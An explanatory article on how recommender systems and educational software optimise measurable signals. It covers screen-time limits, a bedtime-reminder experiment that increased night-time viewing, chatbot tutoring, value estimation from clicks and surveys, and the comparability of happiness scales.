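The tool in the experiment differed from those on most people's phones. The researchers helped participants set limits that matched their stated ideal screen time, and expect that merely offering the tool would have had less effect. According to their policy brief, people can immediately override most built-in limits, including those in Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing. Few people use such tools, partly because companies place them deep in settings menus.

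In March 2023 TikTok introduced a daily limit of 60 minutes for minors, which they can easily bypass or switch off. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. According to the complaint, the time-limit prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day in a TikTok experiment, a fall of 1.4%. The adults in the other experiment, who had firmer limits, cut their use by 16%, but they were volunteers who had chosen the limits themselves.

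The complaint also alleges that reduced screen time was not one of TikTok's three measures of the feature's success. The first was public trust gained through media coverage. The company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

The evidence on Instagram's Take a Break tool mostly concerns how many teenagers turned it on. The tool, introduced in 2021, suggests a pause after a set time. Early figures in Meta's *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021) show that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Figures for overall use emerged in August 2026, at a trial in which US states accused Meta of designing its apps to hook children. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in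 defense of Meta* (2026) reports that, according to an internal document, only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature at one point. Android Authority's *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (2026) reports that a former Meta data scientist put the share who used it properly at 0.165% to 0.2%.

These figures can all be correct. If two teenagers in a thousand set a reminder and both keep it, 100% of those who set one keep it, but only 0.2% of all teenagers use one. A company can calculate both percentages from its usage records, and Meta published the more favourable one, the share who keep the reminder after setting it.

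The data scientist also testified that Meta had rejected a proposal to switch the reminders on by default because of its core metrics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Meta made them the default on teenagers' accounts in late 2024. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the court that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped" and that the change had made the low early uptake irrelevant. Meta's lawyers argued that even a tiny share of its users amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers. Meta then settled, agreeing to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures (Scripps News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*).

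If a reminder is on by default, nobody has to opt in, but teenagers can still dismiss it. In July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that the time tools on Instagram and Facebook, including those on by default for teenagers, do not meaningfully reduce use. It had made a similar criticism of TikTok in February, saying in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that users can easily dismiss the tools. According to Euronews (2026), TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and said that experts do not agree on a single way to regulate screen time.

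A company might even use breaks to bring people back more often. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, treat a user's interest as a resource that runs down with use and recovers with rest. They borrow their equations from ecology, where predators that eat too many prey eventually go hungry. Let λ be the rate at which someone asks the app for something to watch, z their interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and p the share of requests that the app answers by suggesting a break. Then

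rate of change of λ = −αλ + β(1−p)zλ

rate of change of z = γz(1−z) − δ(1−p)zλ

Here α is the speed at which the urge to return fades, β the pull of good recommendations, γ the speed at which interest recovers and δ the speed at which watching wears it down. The user's habits settle where both rates of change are zero:

z = α / (β(1−p))

λ = (γ/δ) × (1−z)/(1−p)

With the invented values α = 0.2, β = 1 and γ/δ = 10 requests a day, and no breaks, interest settles at 0.2 and the user makes 8 requests a day. If the app answers 60% of requests with a break, interest settles at 0.5 and requests rise to 12.5 a day. Only 40% of those requests bring up something to watch, so the user sees 5 items a day instead of 8. Breaks therefore increase usage measured in requests but reduce usage measured in items.

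Saig and Rosenfeld show that well-timed breaks can raise long-term engagement, which they define as the number of interactions. They tested the method on simulated users built from two real datasets, so it is unknown whether real people would respond this way. The model also assumes that users take the breaks.

### A campaign to send people to bed

The European Commission also criticised TikTok for disregarding how long minors spend on the app at night. Night-time use is easy to record, and one platform has tried to reduce it in a very large experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the results.

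The platform is one of China's largest short-video apps, with more than 400 million users a day. The average user gets about 400 videos in their feed and spends about 1.8 hours on the app each day. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips, most under 30 seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. The company promoted this as a public-spirited effort and also used it to study how a change in ranking affects users and the recommender.

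Before the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to receive the reminders more often. The change to the value function was a single added term:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The constant b raised the scores of reminder videos only for users in the chosen group, between 1 and 5 a.m., and until the user had received one reminder. The higher score made it possible for a reminder to replace a video the user would otherwise have seen, but didn't guarantee that one would appear. For most people, this changed at most one of the day's 400 videos.

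Luo and colleagues studied 200,000 users who had been active on the first day, half from each group. In the boosted group, 18.48% received at least one reminder, compared with 2.26% in the control group. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Among these users, the two groups received reminders at nearly the same rate and used the app equally, as expected if the boost worked as intended.

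Among the rest, the campaign had the opposite of its intended effect.

| Measure during the campaign | Everyone assigned to the boost | People who saw a reminder because of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Time watching live streams | No detectable change | No detectable change |

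The middle column compares the two groups as the platform assigned them, including the four-fifths of the boosted group who never saw a reminder. To get the last column, the researchers assumed that the boost affected only people who saw a reminder because of it. The boost raised the share who saw a reminder by 16.22 percentage points, so on that assumption about 16% of the group account for the whole difference. Dividing 14.75 by 0.1622 gives about 91%, close to the published figure, which uses a slightly different baseline. A company deciding whether to run such a campaign needs the middle column, because it includes the people the boost would fail to reach.

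On a day with 1.8 hours of use, an increase of 2.18% is a little over two minutes. Luo and colleagues could not publish some of the platform's averages, so the rise in night-time use cannot be converted into minutes. Their calculation treats each user's eight days as separate observations, which overstates its precision. Even if eight days of data from a user contained no more information than one day, the margins of error would grow less than threefold, and both increases would still be too large to be due to chance.

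The effect also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks and then returned to normal, but night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

### Why the reminders kept people up

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the reminders. If it underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any, so the person has little chance to correct the estimate. The researchers add that updating a recommendation policy is costly, so the system may not respond to a few weak signals. The boost showed a celebrity to people who would not otherwise have seen one. Some of them watched, and the system recorded their interest in the celebrity but not the clip's message to leave. It then adjusted their feeds, and the adjustment remained after the boost ended.

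The mix of videos in the feeds gives this account some support. In the boosted group, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.85% relative to its usual level during the campaign, and the share about books fell by 2.42%. Categories that had often appeared in the same feeds as celebrity entertainment before the experiment tended to gain more. Both patterns continued over the eight weeks after the campaign. A message that had only amused people or reminded them of the app would be unlikely to change the mix of 38 video categories in this way. Live streams, which the boosted feed did not rank, gained no viewers, so people had probably not become fonder of the platform as a whole.

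Other results fit less well. If the system had discovered an unmet taste for celebrities, celebrity entertainment should have gained a lot, but its share rose by only 0.58% in the eight weeks after the campaign, compared with 3.89% for games. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates point that way, but the differences between these people and the others are small enough to be due to chance. The platform's ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who stay up later may get a different mix of videos for that reason alone. Some of the change in the feeds could therefore be a result of the extra night-time use instead of its cause.

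People also became more likely to watch the videos the feed recommended in almost every category, including those unrelated to celebrities. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system had become better at choosing particular videos within each category, but acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a general improvement in how people felt about the platform. The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign increased night-time use, but it does not show why.

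The experiment recorded use of one app but not sleep. Someone watching videos at 3 a.m. might have been awake without the app, working a night shift or watching a rival service. Some may have made up for lost sleep by sleeping later. The increase makes lost sleep likely but doesn't show how much anyone lost. In the study by Allcott and colleagues, which tried to reduce use, people who received the bonus or the limits said they lost less sleep to their phones, though this was again self-reported rather than measured.

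A feed optimised for sleep itself would need to record when each user fell asleep and woke, for instance with a wristband. It would get only one figure per night to judge several hundred recommendations, but a reaction to almost every video, so it would learn much faster from clicks than from sleep. A company could instead stop recommending videos after a chosen hour. This requires no learning, so there is no risk of the recommender learning the wrong thing from users' responses. TikTok has also shown users videos encouraging them to leave the app. According to the Kentucky complaint, an executive called these "useful" as talking points but "not altogether effective".

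### Choosing the next exercise

Software that picks items to improve a recorded result has a longer history in education. A maths program chooses the next exercise much as a feed chooses the next video, but its designers judge it by what the student can do afterwards.

Many such programs keep a running estimate of whether the student has mastered each skill, a method known as knowledge tracing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program starts with a 50% chance that a student can add fractions. Students who can do it answer correctly 90% of the time, and students who cannot still guess correctly 20% of the time. After one correct answer, the estimate becomes

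(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

A wrong answer would instead have lowered it to about 0.11. A second correct answer raises it to about 0.95, and the program might then move on to multiplying fractions. (Full versions also allow for what the student learns from each exercise.)

A program can also learn from experience which order of exercises leads to the best test results. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different choices and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2019) reviewed the experiments in *Where's the Reward?* and found that over half of the studies reported significantly better results than with simpler ways of ordering the material. The approach worked best when designers constrained it with psychological theories of how people learn. Reinforcement learning often failed to beat a simpler method, even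 though it had a test score to optimise and researchers had worked on the problem since the 1960s.

The estimate of a student's skill is also reliable only if the student does the work. Suppose the student copies answers from a chatbot and therefore gets 90% right whether or not they can add fractions. A correct answer is then no evidence of skill, so the estimate should stay at 50%. A program that still uses a 20% chance of a lucky guess will raise it to 95% after two correct answers and move on.

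### Practice scores and exam scores

In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how practising with a chatbot affects students' learning. They ran the experiment in maths classes at a high school in Turkey, with nearly a thousand students. Some students practised without AI, some with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and some with a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam on the same material without AI.

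| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Anyone choosing between the two chatbots by practice scores would have picked the better one, but would also have concluded that both were better than no AI. In the exam, one did harm and the other brought no detectable gain. Practice and exam consist of the same kind of question with the same right answers, but the practice score became a poor proxy because the student no longer produced it alone.

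Other research suggests that how help is designed matters more than whether a computer gives it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that tutoring software built before generative AI improved learning, and early evidence that chatbots can too when designers structure the help carefully. It also describes a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first when they used AI, while their expertise gradually declined. A clinic that recorded only output would have missed the decline in expertise.

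An exam only samples what students know, but it can show that a favourable impression is wrong. In the Turkish trial, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so a survey at the end of the lesson would have missed the harm. Researchers found it by comparing practice scores with later exam results. Similarly, without a record of who was still watching at 3 a.m., the Chinese platform could have cited its videos of 28 celebrities telling people to go to bed as evidence that it was helping them sleep.

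## Estimating value from clicks and surveys

A platform cannot directly test whether a tweet was worth reading, so to rank tweets by their value to the reader, it has to estimate that value from the data it records. Choosing by hand how much weight to give each signal can go badly wrong. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. Milli and colleagues recount that internal evidence then linked the heavy weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxic content.

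Designers can replace some of this guesswork in two ways. They can pick one behaviour whose meaning they think they know and use it to infer what all the others indicate about value. They can also survey some users and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

### A model built around one button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used Twitter's "See less often" button. They fitted a model to three days of users' responses to notifications that recommended a tweet, such as a message that several people had just liked it. The inversion problem requires an explicit theory of how value produces behaviour, and their model provides one in three parts.

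- V is the value of the tweet to the user, 1 if they value it and 0 if they do not. Nobody observes it.
- B is the list of recorded behaviours, such as opening the notification, replying, retweeting or lingering for more than six seconds. Each is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not.
- A is the anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value the designer states outright. Here it is pressing "See less often". The researchers assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value, so P(V=1 | A=1) = 0.

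The aim is to find P(V=1 | A, B), the probability that the user valued the tweet given everything they did. A platform could then rank by this probability instead of a hand-weighted sum.

The designer also draws a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. For example, an arrow goes from opening a notification to replying, because a user cannot reply without seeing the tweet. A behaviour's parents are the things with arrows into it. The method needs three assumptions about the anchor.

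1. Whatever else the user did, the anchor carries information about value. In symbols, P(A=1 | B=b, V=1) ≠ P(A=1 | B=b, V=0) for every combination of behaviours b.
2. The anchor affects no other recorded behaviour, so no arrows lead out of it. This is reasonable for a button that people usually press last. The chance of pressing then depends only on the anchor's parents: P(A | V, B) = P(A | parents of A).
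3. Once someone has pressed the button, its other parents give no further information about value. If W stands for those parents, P(V=1 | A=1, W) = P(V=1 | A=1).

For any combination of behaviours b, the people who did b consist of those who valued the tweet and those who did not. This gives two equations:

P(b, A=0) = P(A=0 | b, V=0) × P(b, V=0) + P(A=0 | b, V=1) × P(b, V=1)

P(b, A=1) = P(A=1 | b, V=0) × P(b, V=0) + P(A=1 | b, V=1) × P(b, V=1)

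The platform can count the left-hand sides from its records. The second and third assumptions, with some inputs from the designer, give the chances of pressing or not pressing. The remaining unknowns are P(b, V=0) and P(b, V=1), and the first assumption guarantees that the equations have exactly one solution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and the designer assumes that users value half of them. Users press the button on 50. By assumption, all 50 presses belong to the 500 unvalued tweets, so the chance of pressing is 10% for an unvalued tweet and zero for a valued one. Users reply to 100 of the tweets, and 2 of those who reply also press the button. Suppose too that replying does not itself affect the chance of pressing. If x is the number of replies to unvalued tweets and y the number to valued ones, then

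98 = 0.9x + 1.0y

2 = 0.1x + 0.0y

The coefficient matrix has rows (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 0), and its inverse has rows (0, 10) and (1, −9). Multiplying the inverse by (98, 2) gives x = 20 and y = 80. There is therefore an 80% chance that a user who replied valued the tweet. If the user replied without pressing the button, the chance is 80/98, or about 82%.

The same answer comes from a shorter formula, which holds in this simple case:

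P(V=0 | b) = P(V=0) × P(A=1 | b) / P(A=1) = 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.2

A behaviour thus counts as a sign of value to the extent that people who do it press the button less often than average.

### Getting the diagram right

The researchers' simplest model treated all behaviours as unrelated to each other once value was known. Nearly all its probabilities came out negative. This would happen in the example if 15 of the 100 people who replied had pressed the button, because the equations would then give 150 unvalued replies and −50 valued ones. A negative probability is at least a clear sign that an assumption is false.

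A better model included every case in which one behaviour requires another. Its probabilities looked sensible, but most behaviours now seemed to lower the probability of value below the starting figure of 0.5. Milli, Belli and Hardt traced this to people who looked at a tweet before deciding that they wanted fewer like it. Users could press the button for fewer such tweets without clicking on the notification or opening it, but they were more likely to press it after doing so. Adding arrows from clicking and opening to the button changed the results considerably.

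| Behaviour | P(V=1) without the added arrows | P(V=1) with them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification in the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watching a video in the tweet | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Following a link in the tweet | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The final model also captured combinations of behaviours that a weighted sum of separate behaviours would miss. It assigned a 0.906 probability of value to a long stay in the app after opening a notification from the home screen, but only 0.641 to a long stay after clicking on one inside the app. People who clicked inside the app were already using Twitter, so less of their stay could be attributed to the notification.

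### What the designers assumed

Several inputs did not come from the data. The researchers set the overall share of valued tweets at 0.5, which matters little for ranking. In the example, a share of 0.7 would raise the figure for replies from 0.80 to 0.88 but leave the order of behaviours unchanged.

They also needed to estimate how often users click on or open tweets they value and tweets they don't, so they compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users clicked on 4% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones, for example, the click rate would be 4% for unvalued tweets and 16% for valued ones, since the two rates must average 10%. If users had valued one in ten of the random notifications, and still half of the chosen ones, the same click rates would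 imply 2.5% for unvalued tweets and 17.5% for valued ones.

Milli, Belli and Hardt call this step a heuristic that needs care. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to get clicks, people would click more on the chosen notifications for reasons unrelated to value. The calculation would then count the extra clicks as signs of value, which is the mistake the method was supposed to avoid.

The assumption about the button matters most. Many annoyed users never press it, but this does not bias the estimate if they are equally likely to press it whatever else they do. In the example, if half of those who pressed the button had not done so, there would be 25 presses in total, including one among the replies. The estimated chance of pressing would fall to 5%, and the equations would still give 20 unvalued replies.

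Silence distorts the estimate when people who behave in a particular way are especially likely to stay silent. Suppose that 60 of the 100 replies were angry replies to unwelcome tweets, but only 2 of these people pressed the button because most felt they had already made their point. The records are the same as before, so the estimate is still 80%, although the true figure is 40%. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, and a feed that used the estimate would promote tweets that provoke angry replies. The researchers mention anger as a reason for replying, yet their model gave replies a value of 0.932. How much of that figure comes from satisfied users and how much from angry ones who ignored the button cannot be determined from their records.

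According to Cunningham and colleagues, only a few percent of users on most platforms use any ranking control apart from following accounts. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. One platform found that it could raise participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find, such as by showing them on every item. Some people also use reports and similar controls to attack accounts or causes they oppose, so using one does not always mean that the person found the item worthless.

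### Asking some users and predicting the rest

A survey can reach people who would never look for a feedback button. The platform asks randomly chosen users a short question about an item, then trains a model on their answers to predict how any user would answer about any item. The platform includes these predictions in its value function, alongside predicted clicks and likes.

Most people ignore satisfaction surveys. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues) reports a response rate of about 2% on a large recommender system at Google. The response rate was also higher where satisfaction was higher, so the raw answers overstate how satisfied users are.

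The usual remedy is to give more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. Suppose 5,000 satisfied and 5,000 dissatisfied users see a survey, and 3% of the satisfied and 1% of the dissatisfied answer it. The platform gets 150 good ratings and 50 bad ones, which suggests 75% of users are satisfied. Dividing each number of ratings by that group's response rate gives 150/0.03 = 5,000 satisfied users and 50/0.01 = 5,000 dissatisfied users, so the correct share is 50%.

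A real platform does not know how satisfied the users who don't respond are, so it has to predict each person's chance of responding from their history, the item and the situation. If two people have similar records but only the satisfied one answers, the weights cannot correct for the other's missing answer. The Google team also capped the weights, because a few rare answers with very large weights would have made the model unstable, but this left the correction incomplete. In a live test, their method still reduced dissatisfying experiences overall, and the reduction was larger among users who rarely answered surveys.

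Predicting survey answers is hard even with good data. One platform told the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The predictions therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers, which is the square of the correlation. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, a model with this correlation will correctly predict which of two random videos a user will rate higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

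Such a prediction is not very informative about any one video, but it can still improve a feed because a recommender chooses from a large stock. Videos in the top tenth by predicted answer would on average get actual answers about 0.35 SD above the mean. Part of the prediction error comes from people rating the same video differently from day to day, which no model could predict.

Milli and colleagues tested their formula, which gives less weight to noisy predictions, on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The resulting weights gave users more value than weights that ignored noise. They also reduced misinformation, although the formula did not include that as a goal.

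Meta has published figures for its own prediction model on Facebook Reels. The model takes the main ranking system's predictions of likes, watch time and other actions, and learns which of them are associated with a high rating on the question about interests. Users' answers confirmed 63.2% of the videos it marked as matching their interests, compared with 48.3% under Meta's earlier rule of thumb. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The improvement in ratings shows that the system got better at earning good answers to the question Meta trained it on, but not whether that question measures the right thing.

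### The wording of the question

Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that users often give significantly different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5. Being worth someone's time is a low standard, so asking whether a post met it hardly separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

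Several platforms have also tried different wordings of survey questions to find one whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees say the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions about recommended videos on a large social media platform in 18 countries. One asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests, another whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question went to a separate sample and received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Without any survey answer, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding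 the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while neither of the other answers made a statistically significant difference.

The question about returning is clearly the best of the three for a company that wants retention, but the result is harder to interpret if the company wants to serve its users. People who cannot put an app down may correctly predict that they will be back tomorrow, while someone may find a repair video well worth their time because it means they don't need to return.

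The same team raised a video's score only if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%, lowered it only if that chance was below 38%, and otherwise left it unchanged. They did this because the predictions were uncertain. Even so, they set the lower threshold so that only about 60% of the videos below it would get a negative answer. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

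### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied what a feed would look like if it followed people's survey answers. Their paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, reports a study of 806 Twitter users in the US in February 2023. PNAS Nexus published it in 2025.

Participants installed a browser extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also obtained the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked, for every tweet, what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the reader now felt about each side.

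| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest tweets first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

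Political tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.75 SD more anger than those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed as a whole, but they liked its political tweets less. Both feeds drew on the accounts each person already followed, so the choice of accounts alone cannot explain the extra anger. However, earlier ranking had probably influenced whom people followed, so the comparison may miss some of ranking's effect.

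The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, and partisan and hostile material than the ranked feed, and more happiness.

But hostility fell because the new feed removed tweets attacking the reader's own side, while the share attacking the other side stayed roughly the same. The feed also showed fewer tweets from political opponents, and the researchers found no significant improvement in how readers felt about those opponents. In the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, by contrast, people's stated preferences favoured their own race less than the feed did. Milli, Carroll and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, not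 just by reflex. If so, giving people time to reflect would not remove this bias.

A small change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own political side. When tweets had equal scores, the researchers gave priority to those without hostility to political opponents instead of choosing at random. This added a goal that the users had not stated, since the researchers had decided that hostility was bad.

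The third feed was a simulation, so nobody used it day to day. It drew on about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. It also used each person's actual answer about each tweet. A platform would have to predict those answers, and if its predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the actual answers, its feed would resemble the simulated one much less closely.

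### Whether the number measures value

Validity is the degree to which a number measures what the people using it think it measures. Milli, Belli and Hardt take five kinds of evidence for validity from a standard handbook on educational and psychological testing, and most of them require more than the platform's logs.

Researchers can ask whether the recorded behaviours cover enough of what they mean by value. If a platform records only clicks, no calculation will extract a worthwhile notion of value from them. Researchers can also find out why people act as they do. Twitter users marked a tweet as a favourite not only to show that they valued it but also to bookmark it or end a conversation, which makes favouriting a poor anchor. Bakhshi and colleagues had eight people think aloud while answering their question about returning, which is a useful but very small check for misunderstandings.

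The Twitter team relied on the model's internal structure. They expected a retweet to be stronger evidence of value than a click, and the final model matched that expectation. The match is less convincing because they had already revised the diagram when earlier results looked wrong. A model adjusted until its results seem reasonable will tend to match its designers' expectations, including mistaken ones.

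A stronger test would compare the estimates with something the model had not used, such as survey answers about the same tweets. The researchers recommend such a comparison but did not report one. They also recommend monitoring what happens after a platform starts ranking by its measure of value. If more users complain or leave, the measure should be re-examined.

Both methods estimate the value of single items. Someone may want to watch each of fifty videos and still regret spending the evening on them, so even a valid measure of each video's value would not be a valid measure of wellbeing. To measure wellbeing, researchers have to ask people about their lives and compare the answers of different people.

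### Comparing happiness scores

Economists have long doubted that such comparisons make sense. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* traces the doubt to the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded their colleagues that nobody could measure feelings and that economics should study behaviour instead. The objection resurfaced when interest in happiness surveys returned in the 1970s.

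People may use the survey scale differently, so that one person's 7 is another's 5. This hardly matters when ranking a single user's feed, because only the order of that user's answers counts. In experiments, random assignment helps because generous and stingy raters will be about equally common in both groups. Random assignment would not help if the feed itself changed how people use the scale, for example by showing them so many glamorous lives that a 10 seemed out of reach.

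Even if everyone uses the scale the same way, averaging the answers treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, and nobody knows whether the steps are equal. Here are invented results for two feeds.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 0, 1, 2 | Average if scored 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old feed | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| New feed | 20% | 55% | 25% | 1.05 | 1.85 |

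From the same survey answers, the new feed scores higher if each step up the happiness scale counts equally, but the old feed scores higher if moving from unhappy to pretty happy counts twice as much as moving from pretty happy to very happy.

Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that happiness surveys have a deeper problem, which is that each answer covers a range of feelings. In one of their examples, 20% of group A answer "not too happy", 60% "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy". In group B the figures are 19%, 53% and 28%. Group B has fewer people at the bottom and more at the top, so its average is higher under any scoring that gives happier answers higher scores.

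Now suppose that the feelings behind the answers follow a bell curve in each group, and set the boundaries between answers at 0 and 1. Group A then has a mean of 0.50 and an SD of 0.59, and group B a mean of 0.60 and an SD of 0.68. Because B is more spread out, its least happy 13% are worse off than the least happy 13% of A. A scale that stretches differences at the unhappy end can therefore put A ahead. Replacing each happiness level X with −e^(−cX) keeps everyone in the same order and gives a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ a new average of

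−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

With c = 2, this is about −0.74 for group A and −0.76 for group B, so A is now happier on average. Bond and Lang prove that a rescaling that reverses the ranking exists whenever two groups have bell curves with different spreads, which is almost always the case in large samples. In the published version, Bond and Lang (2019) examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found none where the data met the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions.

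Bond and Lang considered tying the scale to an outcome such as suicide, much as the Twitter model ties value to a button. But the ranking of two groups could then depend on which outcome the researcher chose, and they ask why one would not study that outcome directly. Twitter at least had a practical reason not to rely on the button alone, because users press it too rarely to guide ranking. The model uses those presses to infer value from common behaviours as well.

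In reply, several researchers accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Rescaling cannot change which group has the happier median member, so some economists suggest comparing medians. However, a feed could make its unhappiest tenth of users much unhappier without changing the median. Others use the time people take to answer. Someone whose happiness lies far from the boundary between two answers tends to decide faster, so response times help indicate where people stand within the range of happiness each answer covers.

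The most systematic reply is by Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. They measure how uneven the steps on a scale would have to be to overturn a result:

C = SD of the steps / largest possible SD of the steps

C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. For the two feeds above, scoring the answers 0, 2, 3 makes the steps two-thirds and one-third of the scale. Their SD is 1/6 and the largest possible is 1/2, so C is about 0.33. In experiments on how people use such scales, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that most departures from equal steps were small and extreme ones were rare. Participants also gave nearly the same results on a continuous scale as on one with separate answers, which suggests that differences among people who give the same answer matter less than Bond and Lang feared.

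They then reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, containing more than 28,000 estimates. About 60% of the results could change direction under some order-preserving rescaling, but only about 25% could under rescalings that fitted how people use scales. Results from natural experiments and precise estimates were more robust. Of the estimates that had less than a one-in-a-thousand probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect, about 95% stayed statistically significant under any order-preserving rescaling. Estimates that only just passed the usual one-in-twenty threshold were fragile.

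The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable than their direction. For instance, the estimated income needed to make up for losing a job varied substantially even under mild rescaling. A value function depends on such ratios because its weights set how much predicted engagement the platform will give up for a gain in wellbeing. An experiment may therefore show that a feed makes people happier, but not how heavily to weight happiness against clicks.

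## How long effects take and how they are traced to recommendations

A recommender can learn from an outcome only after the outcome has appeared, whatever weight the platform gives to wellbeing. A click comes within seconds of a recommendation, while a new habit or a lasting change in mood may take months. The causal horizon is the time from a recommendation until its effect on an outcome is detectable. It depends partly on how many people a platform observes, because a small effect may exist for weeks before there is enough data to tell it from chance.

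Even changes in how often people use an app can take months. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed 2 million people who rarely visited a large platform where Google tests its recommenders. Only about 2.3% of them had become frequent visitors five months later. Among those who became frequent visitors within ten months, the median time was 14 weeks. It is mostly unknown how long users' feelings about a service take to change. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) found little or no published research on how long a change takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts.

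### Why a longer horizon makes learning harder

The effect of one recommendation is hard to isolate over two months, because work, illness, money and friends also affect a person's mood, and holidays and commuting also affect how much they listen to. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) compare attributing months of use to one recommendation with measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. At Spotify, they tested two ways of choosing a single podcast recommendation and measured the total time users spent on podcasts over the next 60 days. Even with 2.56 million recommendations, they could not tell the two apart on this measure, although narrower measures showed that one was much better.

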